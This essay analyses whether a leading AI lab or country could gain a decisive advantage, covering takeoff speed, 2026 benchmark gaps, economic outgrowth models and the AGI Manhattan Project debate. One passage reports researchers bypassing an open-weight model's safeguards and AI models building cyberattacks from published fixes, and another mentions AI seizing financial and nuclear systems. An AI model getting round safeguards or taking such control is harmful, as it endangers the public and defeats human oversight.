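Bostrom judges whether one project could get decisively ahead by comparing the length of the takeoff with the gap between the first project and the second. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time and none will get far enough ahead to dominate. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen.

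To estimate the gap, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed:

| Technology | Who was first | How far behind the other was |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 month |
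| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | 4 months |
| Several warheads on one missile, each with its own target | United States, 1970 | 60 months |

With gaps like these, a fast takeoff would probably have one winner and a slow one would have several contenders. But six races between the same two countries are a small sample, and the dates depend on what counts as success. If success means a long test flight, the Soviet Union won the missile race, because its R-7 first made one in August 1957, more than a year before the American Atlas flew its full range.

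All six technologies also needed a lot of special hardware. Bostrom suggests that AI may be more like a mathematical invention. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. Academics independently discovered the same ideas in 1976 and 1978. Britain therefore had a secret lead of several years, though it seems to have made little use of it.

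### Why six months could mean almost anything

Bostrom also explains how a project could win even if a rival started its own takeoff before the leading project had finished. Suppose that going from human level to superintelligence takes a year. The AI takes nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would then have a superintelligence three months before its rival's AI reached the self-improving stage.

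The general version is a short formula. If capability doubles every d months, a project with a lead of L months has 2^(L/d) times the capability of its rival:

| Capability doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

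Two people who agree that the leader is six months ahead can still disagree by a factor of 45 about the size of its advantage if they expect AI to improve at different speeds. The dispute over whether a lead is big enough is therefore mostly about the speed of takeoff.

The formula assumes that both projects improve at the same rate. Grace points out that before an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Once the AI does most of that work, the leader might speed up while its rival does not, and the lead would grow in months as well as in capability.

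However, a lead in capability does not bring a proportional lead in power. A laboratory that can design chips 64 times as fast as its rival still has to wait for somebody to build the factory. But a small advantage could be enough to find a flaw in an enemy's computer network before the enemy does.

### The gaps in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. These reference points are arbitrary, so a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, the highest score has risen steadily by about 14 points a year. That makes it possible to convert a gap in points into a rough gap in months.

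The leading American AI companies are very close. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it came out on 9 November, compared with 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That five-point gap represents about four months of progress at the usual rate. But on 17 November Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2, so Anthropic's clear lead lasted about a week.

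Who leads can also depend on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind an earlier Claude model's 167.

China is further behind. Every model that has held the top score since 2023 has been American. In a comparison of models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed models by four months on average, or 8 points.

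At 14 points a year, though, 8 points should take about seven months. Much of the difference can come from how analysts measure the gap. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so there is rarely an older leading model with the same score as the follower's. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways around this. An analyst can count from the leading model just above the follower's score, which makes the gap look short, or from the one just below it, which makes the gap look long. scaling01 prefers the third way, which is to fit a smooth line to each group and measure the distance between the lines.

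The length of the lead depends a good deal on which earlier model is used for comparison. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, while GPT-5, which scored slightly less than Kimi, was more than eight months old. The uncertainty range for Kimi's score was 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap.

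Other measures put the American lead at only a few per cent, but a gap that small can represent months of progress. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), researchers at Stanford University put the lead at 2.7 per cent. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put it at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6 scored 5 per cent below OpenAI's best model of the same week, a gap equal to more than six months of progress at the usual rate.

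By December the gap looked much larger on another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), gives scores of 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for the best OpenAI and Google models, and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. Kimi ranked twelfth, down from fourth on the previous version of the index. Artificial Analysis had added harder tests in late October, so part of the sudden gap came from the tests rather than the models. Qi still thinks the new tests are fairer, because they put more weight on long software projects and difficult scientific problems.

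All these figures leave out models that companies have not released. A laboratory's real lead could therefore be longer than its public one, and nobody outside the company can measure it.

If the public figures are roughly right, China is about as far behind the United States in AI as the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the satellite race, or somewhat further. The gap is much smaller than the Soviet Union's in the atomic bomb in 1945. At the recent pace of progress, the lead gives the United States a commercial advantage and perhaps a military one. The advantage would be far bigger in a takeoff lasting a few weeks, but steady progress of 14 points a year doesn't look like the start of one.

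### What shortens a lead and what lengthens it

Bostrom compares the second project to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader, sheltered from the wind. The follower saves effort because copying is easier than inventing. But a project that falls too far behind may no longer be able to understand or use what the leader is doing, just as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter.

Followers get some of this protection from published research and from engineers who bring what they know to a new employer. Even learning that something is possible helps a rival, because it then knows the work is worth funding.

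The leader's products also help followers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models, and of using those models as research assistants. Distillation lets a follower benefit from each new release, but it is better for catching up than for overtaking, and it still takes a fair amount of computing power. It also works only if the leader lets customers use its best model.

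Theft could be quicker, because someone who stole a model's weights would not need to train anything. Bostrom thought that a project might need many months to switch to a rival's better approach, even if it could watch that rival closely. One reader of Grace's summary asked why a government with access to the leader's code could not run it. Another replied that the government's computers might be different, or that it might take a while to accept that its own technology would not win. The first reader's argument is stronger if the thief has enough chips, but a thief with few chips could run only a few copies.

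Chips are the largest American advantage. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Computing power also helps a laboratory find better algorithms by letting it run more experiments. Private investment in AI is $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a 23-fold difference, according to Stanford figures in The Next Web.

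The United States has seven times as many chips as China and 23 times the private money for AI, yet its lead is perhaps only seven months. The real ratios are probably smaller, because the Chinese government also spends on AI and Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries. Still, a country might have to do much more than outspend its rival to gain a lead of several years.

American policy now aims to make it harder for followers to catch up. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That is still shorter than the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for.

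Qi thinks a newer cause may matter more, namely that American companies have begun to use their best models to build the next ones. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect this feedback to make even a small lead impossible to close. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the case for racing and note that losing would be much less frightening if the loser could catch up in time.

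Using AI to do AI research might also stop leaks. Bostrom observes that an AI has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe. But automated research lengthens the lead only if the leader's AI is a better researcher than the follower's. A laboratory that can rent or download a model four months behind the best gets much of the same help.

The scores show little sign of a widening lead so far. Fable 5.2 did better than the earlier trend predicted, as it would if research had sped up, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point.

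### Claude Mythos Preview

One AI capability has already spread from a single company to the public, so the length of that company's lead can be measured. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up and gave trusted defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, in which they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

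The lead was short. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete attacks by itself. Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated attempts, depending on the technique. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

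Four months may slightly understate the gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may be good at the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but not quite as good.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested an AI model on fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. In an offline experiment, the model used those fixes to work out attacks on six recent versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. Defenders who find a flaw first can therefore still fail to protect users in time, because attackers can use the published fix to locate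 the flaw.

A flaw that users have patched stays patched after the lead ends, so even a four-month lead can have a lasting benefit. But there were many more flaws to find. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October that people in the industry called "Black October". He thinks this is when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, and expects the number of known vulnerabilities to keep rising for a long time before levelling off.

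## Can the leader in AI come to dominate the world economy?

A lead of a few months leaves little time to build anything, but a country could use it to start growing faster than everyone else. If the difference in growth lasted, that country would end up producing nearly all of the world's output. The leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Tom Davidson explored this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), though he calls the argument speculative.

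### From a quarter of world output to nearly all of it

Suppose a country starts with 26 per cent of world output, about the American share, and AI lets it grow by 20 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. Its output relative to the rest of the world's then rises by about 16.5 per cent a year (1.20 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 1.165).

| Time spent growing faster | Leader's share of world output |
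|---|---|
| 7 months | 28% |
| 5 years | 43% |
| 7 years | 51% |
| 10 years | 62% |
| 21 years | 90% |
| 37 years | 99% |

After 37 years, the rest of the world would produce three times as much as at the start, but the leader would produce about 850 times as much.

No large country has kept up anything like that pace. China grew by about 10 per cent a year for three decades, largely by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. A shortage of energy alone could stop the leader. The United States uses roughly 3 terawatts from all sources. If its energy use rose in step with an 850-fold increase in output, it would need more energy than all the sunlight that reaches American soil. The leader would have to become far more energy-efficient or find energy somewhere else.

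Davidson expects very fast growth because AI could end the shortage of workers. A country today can turn extra output into more machines, but not into more people to run them. If AI and robots could do every job, a factory that made robots would be making workers too. More output would pay for more labour, which would produce more output, and the growth rate itself would keep rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much. He illustrates the idea with a simple formula:

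Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment equals k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If two economies start at 60 and 40, and the larger one is growing at 6 per cent a year, their paths soon separate:

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
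|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The formula gives infinite output before the end of year 17, so it must break down before then. How fast robots and factories can multiply determines whether that happens before or after the larger economy has pulled far ahead of the smaller one. Davidson thinks output would have to double at least every couple of years, and that at the limits of technology it could double in weeks.

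The formula also treats each country as isolated. Countries that trade with each other grow together, so a bloc of all the other countries would outgrow an America with 25 per cent of world output. Davidson concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

He thinks the United States could come to dominate the world economy, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. An eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would bring the American share to 73 per cent. But Britain started from a tiny share. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, it produced only about 9 per cent of world output in 1870, when it was the leading industrial power. There is no precedent for a country going from 25 per cent to 73. A coalition would find this easier, since the United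 States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

No country can make everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which the United States would take years to replace. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output and could then pull ahead, and other countries, knowing this, might accept a trade deal on its terms. The leader has this bargaining power only if both sides lose about equally. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output lost two-thirds of its output while the others lost one-third of theirs, its share would fall to 43 per cent.

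### Keeping the technology at home

Davidson finds fairly convincing the objection that other countries could copy the technology, as Japan, South Korea and China did when they grew faster than the United States for decades. In the example above, if the rest of the world also began to grow at 20 per cent after five years, the leader's share would stop rising at 43 per cent. If the delay were seven months, roughly China's average lag in AI models, the share would stop at 28 per cent. A delay would matter more if growth kept accelerating, because the leader would have sped up again by the time others copied its technology.

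American companies would probably spread the technology themselves. An AI that can think but has few robots needs factories and people to carry out its ideas, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson pictures American AI telling workers in Germany how to build better robots with the machines they already have. If several AI companies competed for the German business, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit. The robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there.

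The US government could forbid such sales, but it would give up growth now for a larger share of the world economy later. Davidson doubts that a democracy would do this to friendly countries. He thinks a small group that had seized power in a coup might, and so might an American-led bloc that wanted to outgrow authoritarian states. Export controls on chips are already a step in that direction.

Members of such a bloc would have to worry about being excluded next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

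Like Bostrom, a commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that automated research would leak less. The commenter goes further, and thinks even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. A small nation could not easily count on that. Even if it kept its research secret, a rival could still buy one of the resulting robots and take it apart.

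Growth on Earth would eventually end, and then the others could catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its position permanent by taking the resources of the solar system while it was still ahead, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. But a country with 60 per cent of world output might be able to claim only 60 per cent of space, in which case expansion would preserve its share without increasing it.

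Davidson also considers whether a single company could do this. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If a company with a monopoly on the best AI started with $1 trillion of robots and factories and doubled them every month, it would pass everyone else in nine months (2⁹ = 512). Davidson originally expected a doubling time of about a year after AGI and thought the company would probably fail. He later gave it better odds, because AI that had already been through an intelligence explosion might design machines that multiply much faster.

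### When does a lead compound?

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, uses a mathematical model to track the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have. Copying narrows these gaps, but the leader's advantage compounds when it learns from using AI or spends its extra income on more hardware.

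If hardware is plentiful, a lead grows by itself when

β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

β measures how much AI improves when it is used more widely, and ρ measures how much its use widens when it improves. λₓ is the rate at which the gap in quality would otherwise close, and λ_z is the same rate for the gap in use. If those rates are 15 and 20 per cent a year, the right-hand side is 0.03. If β and ρ are both 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.04, which is enough for the lead to grow. So a lead could compound even if rivals copied steadily and AI never improved itself.

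Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with random values. In about 20 per cent of runs the follower caught up. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. To do that, the leader's economy has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. In the remaining runs the gap was still widening after 20 years, but on average the leader was only 30 per cent richer.

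These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. In 96 per cent of the runs with a hundredfold gap, a lead in AI quality reinforced itself, as in an intelligence explosion. Sytsma drew the strength of this effect from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so about five in eight of all runs assumed a self-reinforcing lead from the start. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion unlikely should expect far fewer hundredfold gaps.

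The simulations are more useful for showing when a follower could still respond. Sytsma assumed that the follower waited until the leader was five times as rich, then tried to restrict the leader's access to hardware and slow its research. A strong version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the runs without self-reinforcing AI, but in only 12 per cent of the runs with it.

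Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can compel others. The followers in the worked example would be three times as rich as today, and some would have nuclear weapons, which remain just as destructive when a rival's economy grows.

### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first with a technology has mattered most even for ordinary economic leadership. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that countries rose by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies. He is responding to an older view that great powers have become dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors", in the words of the political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*.

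The Second Industrial Revolution, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, is one of Ding's main cases. Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, and its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes. But the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to American manufacturers adopting machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another. American colleges helped by training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, while Germany was stronger in advanced science.

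The United States also had more land, minerals and people than either rival, so diffusion cannot be the whole explanation. But Ding's theory fits a more recent case, Japan's failure to overtake the United States. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, recalls that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake them through its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors.

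If Ding is right, the country with the best model could lose the economic contest to one that uses a slightly worse model throughout its economy. CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* likewise warns that the United States and China may not gain the most from AI, because labour markets, public finances and social readiness also matter. Anthropic treats domestic adoption as a separate front in the AI competition for much the same reason.

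In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding finds that China is at a disadvantage in AI diffusion, although it is often said to have the advantage. He points to its limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds it unclear whether China has an advantage in diffusion, despite Beijing's emphasis on it.

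In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate what an AI system can do from its power, meaning how far it can change the world around it. People can limit that power by deciding what the system may control. The essay also separates progress in AI methods from the slower process of making products and getting organisations to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too.

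All this evidence comes from technologies that could not install themselves. A dynamo could not redesign a factory or train its staff, but an AGI might do both, in which case a shortage of engineers would no longer hold a country back. The country would still face safety rules, customers' distrust and managers who did not want to hand over control. An AI that was good at installing itself would also help the leader's rivals, since Davidson's German factory could adopt American AI quickly too.

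### Five ways AGI could shift power

CNAS does not try to predict whether AGI will arrive. *Superpowers and AGI*, which Jacob Stokes wrote for the think tank in August 2026, assumes that it is imminent or already exists, and identifies five ways it could change the balance between Washington and Beijing:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the world's information environment
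- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the technology.

Losing control of AGI could weaken the country that has it. So could AI putting many people out of work, if they turned against their government. Stokes recommends programmes to soften the effect on society.

AGI would not automatically produce the gains either. Stokes argues that it would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. An AGI that could design a warship would add little if it cost more to run than a team of naval architects, or if the shipyards were already full. He thinks turning capability into power could sometimes be unworkable.

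Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. That advice makes sense only if the country in second place can still catch up. He also notes that AGI might arrive gradually and out of sight, in which case neither government would know for certain which was ahead.

### What AI has added to output so far

The United States leads in AI, so its economy should offer some early evidence. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how much building data centres has raised GDP. Spending on data centres and their equipment runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP, but by the third quarter of 2026 it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. The spending and the accompanying rise in share prices together raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent.

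The effect is small mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment. Spending had risen by 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports. For now, American spending on AI creates a lot of business for factories in other countries, as Davidson's argument about physical inputs would suggest.

Furman left out any gains from workers using AI, which he calls "debatable and not large". In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), Feng Difan (冯, 2026) reports a forecast that Furman gave a Chinese business newspaper in July. He expected annual labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, not to the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. If a country with 26 per cent of world output grew one percentage point a year faster than everyone else, it would need more than a century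 to reach half of world output.

Furman thinks perhaps a tenth of companies have worked out how to use AI well, while most have hardly begun. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that adoption was growing rapidly but most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They judged its effect on national productivity to be small so far.

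AI has gone furthest in software, but even there much of the gain never reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match, according to a September 2026 account from MIT Sloan.

Suppose that writing code takes 36 per cent of the time needed for a release, and that testing, reviewing and deciding what to build take the other 64 per cent. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, a release takes 77 per cent as long as before (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8), so a team can make 30 per cent more releases in the same time. Even if coding took no time at all, the team could make only 56 per cent more.

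The limit in this calculation exists because people still do the other 64 per cent of the work, so present figures cannot settle what a superintelligence would do. An AI that also did that work would remove the limit, and Davidson's argument is about AI that can do everything, including physical work. Automating the last tasks could therefore matter more than all the progress before it. But those tasks may stay hard to automate for a long time, and growth may stay modest until they are automated.

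Official forecasts do not help much with this question. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) observes that many developing countries have been growing faster than the richest ones for 25 years, and predicts that AI will transform the American economy. In April 2026, White House economists discussed AI's effect on GDP in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* but mostly left out AGI. They cited the economist Robin Hanson's view that AI able to do every human task would bring explosive growth and a very different world.

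Accelerating growth would also be hard to recognise at first. Under Davidson's formula, an economy that grows at 3 per cent today would be growing at only 4.3 per cent in ten years, so national output is a poor early warning. A clearer sign would be if one country's production of chips, robots and power plants began to double every year or two, with hardly any extra workers, long before any other country's did.

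## What would a Manhattan Project for AGI win, and what did the first one win?

Economic growth would take years, at best, to give one country dominance. The Manhattan Project took less than four years to give the United States a weapon no other country had. Some supporters of a national effort to build AGI take the project as their model. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted 49 months, long enough for historians to study what the United States gained from it.

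### The recommendation of November 2024

Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to advise it on trade and security. The first of 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, and added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that was only as good as humans would meet the first condition but not the second. The first describes what most researchers call AGI, and the second describes superintelligence. Congress could not have used this definition to tell when the programme had succeeded.

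The commissioners wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others. In 2007 the Pentagon gave this rating to the mine-resistant vehicles it was rushing to Iraq. If AI chips had this rating, Nvidia would have to fill the project's orders before those of its commercial customers.

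In the chapter behind the recommendation, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the commissioners wrote that whichever country leads in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor", particularly where being first is an advantage. Their evidence mostly concerned who led in existing AI. Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Three American companies had 67 per cent of the world's cloud computing market, and the three largest Chinese ones had about 8 per cent. The commissioners also described China's interest in military AI and cited an estimate that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy.

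This evidence supports the weak form of the claim about AI and power, but it does not show that the first country to build AGI would gain anything the second could not get soon afterwards.

One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely replied that the Commission had given no evidence for this. The 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending a race to build it. Lovely also found errors that an AI specialist would have caught, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

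Some readers thought Lovely was too harsh. One pointed out that the errors didn't affect whether AGI mattered, and that China's leaders could have changed their plans since 2017, the date of the main document Lovely cited. Lovely answered that the Commission's failure to find evidence of a Chinese race was itself fairly convincing. That argument is weaker because not everything the commissioners knew is public. They also received classified briefings and put some of what they learned in a classified annex.

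Commissioner Michael Kuiken later defended the proposal in an interview with Axios, after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 had surprised many Americans. He said the United States should assume that China's progress could surprise it at any time, and should not rely on its intelligence agencies for a warning. But a government that followed this rule would race whether or not it had a rival, because it would never treat a lack of evidence as a reason to stop.

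Axios also asked whether humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged risks, but said he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese government. His preference makes sense if someone can control AGI, but Axios had asked whether anyone could.

### Two objections to the plan

In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) called the plan a "suicide race". He expected AGI to set off an intelligence explosion and objected, as in his reply to Amodei, that nobody knows how to control the result. He said countries in a race would have no time to find out. He wanted the United States to build "Tool AI" for industry, science, health care and defence instead.

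Tegmark overstates how much experts agree, as many are more hopeful about controlling AGI. But he doesn't dispute the commissioners' premise about power. He expects AGI to be strong enough to take over the financial and nuclear systems that keep the United States secure. He objects that the AI, rather than Washington, would hold that power.

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, dispute the premise in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They want the United States to lead in AGI, but they think it is "dangerous and misguided" to treat AGI as a wonder weapon that brings a decisive advantage simply by existing. They expect it to be useful in countless fields, so the country that applies it best would gain the most.

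They recommend the Apollo programme as a better model. By their figures, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with many other uses, whereas the Manhattan Project was secret, military and devoted to one weapon. An Apollo-style programme for AI would pay for education, safety research, shared data and new power stations. It would also help small businesses adopt AI, as agricultural advisers once helped farmers adopt new methods.

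Chessen and Martell also doubt that the United States would win a contest of giant construction projects. They report that China planned to build 150 nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States. A secret military project could also push China into the race that Washington wants to avoid.

Apollo fits their argument less well than they suggest, because it was also a race with a communist rival towards a single goal. But its outcome supports their doubts about wonder weapons. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, and the Soviet Union never did. This complete victory brought the United States prestige and useful technology, but no control over the Soviet Union.

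### What Washington did instead

Congress had not created the Commission's programme by December 2026. In the defence act it passed in December 2025, it took the much smaller step of telling the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including AGI.

President Trump had made the same comparison a month earlier, in an order he signed on 24 November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Trump assigned the effort to the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories grew out of the original project. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, reports that officials also compared the mission's scale to Apollo's.

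The order tells the department to connect government supercomputers and scientific data, train models for particular sciences, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses. The department must also review which laboratories have robots that could run experiments under an AI's direction. The order does not mention AGI. According to CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*, the goal is to double American scientific productivity in ten years, which would require growth of about 7 per cent a year. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to speed up science about tenfold.

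Genesis is also much smaller than the Manhattan Project it invokes. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reports that several federal agencies are contributing. The mission's $5 billion is a twentieth of what Chessen and Martell think a modern Manhattan Project would cost in a single year.

In October 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* listed 12 new awards worth $159 million, in a first-year portfolio of 297 projects. The winners will simulate a fusion device, map underground heat, extract rare-earth elements and help run particle accelerators. The announcement's title sounds like the Commission's plan only because Trump renamed AI "superintelligence". Some agencies still use the term "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among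 federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

A state programme to build AGI would compete to invent the most capable AI. Genesis mostly applies AI to science, so it is an attempt to convert AI capability into results. Robotic laboratories could run more experiments, which should help with Kelly's objection that thinking cannot replace them. Genesis may also take money from other research, although in Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Darío Gil, who leads the effort, disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to it.

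The Commission has also looked at other ways to gain an advantage in AI. *Two Loops*, a paper it published in March 2026, warns that China could gain an advantage by using AI throughout its factories and collecting the data they produce. China could do this with open models that need less computing power, so export controls on training chips might not prevent it. In November, the Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* covered the technologies behind AI, from hardware to applications, and made 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia named AI, chips and data security as the report's main subjects.

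Others want the state to take over AI for reasons that have little to do with China. The journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), and he wants to take it away from American "oligarchs".

### The German bomb that was not coming

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941.

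Germany dropped out of the race eight months later, in June 1942. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. German scientists kept working on a reactor but had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction by the end of the war.

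The Americans did not know this in 1942, and their fear was reasonable given what they did know. In November 1944 an American intelligence team examined captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards because he thought it no longer had a purpose. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

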